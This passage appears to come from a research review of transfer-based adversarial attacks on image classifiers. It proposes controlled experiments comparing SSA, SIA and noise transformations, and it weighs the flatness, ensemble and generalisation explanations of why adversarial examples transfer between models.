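A decisive experiment would compare SSA's frequency mask without the noise, SIA's block operations without the noise, and noise alone, using the same surrogates, momentum, perturbation budget and number of gradient evaluations for each. Running all three with 20 copies per iteration and again with several hundred would show whether one of them does worse only because it needs more averaging.

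The experimenter would also have to match the amount of distortion. One comparison should match average pixel change, and a second should match how often the surrogate still classifies the copies correctly. The second is needed because shifting a striped shirt by a few pixels changes many pixel values without making the shirt harder to recognise.

For each finished example, the experimenter would record the loss on the surrogate, how much that loss drops nearby (on average and at worst), and the success rate on many victim models. If flatness explains transfer, examples with the same surrogate loss and flatness should transfer equally well, whichever transformation produced them. If the ensemble account is right, transfer should still depend on the transformation, and the transformations that transfer best should give gradients closest to those of the victims.

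The generalisation account is a reason to also measure the loss on new random copies that the attack didn't use. If the example does much worse on the new copies than on the old ones, it has overfitted to the old ones, and using more copies should help. If it does equally well on both but fails on the victims, the altered surrogates don't resemble the victims closely enough.

Researchers have done parts of this. Long and colleagues compared masks on frequencies with masks on pixels at equal average distortion, and tested SSA's noise and mask separately. Liu and colleagues compared block-based and other spatial attacks using equal numbers of copies (10 to 101 in the later version of their paper), but included neither SSA nor plain noise. Guo and colleagues varied noise and transformations with similar amounts of computation, but they also transformed every noisy copy in OPS.

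The evidence on flatness itself is weaker. Ge and colleagues plotted the surrogate's loss around PGN's examples for two randomly chosen images, and the surfaces were broader than those of other gradient-based attacks. Qiu and colleagues report that their attack reaches flatter maxima than RAP and PGN. Neither study compares frequency, block and noise transformations at equal distortion, so it is unknown whether flatness explains why SSA's and SIA's examples transfer.
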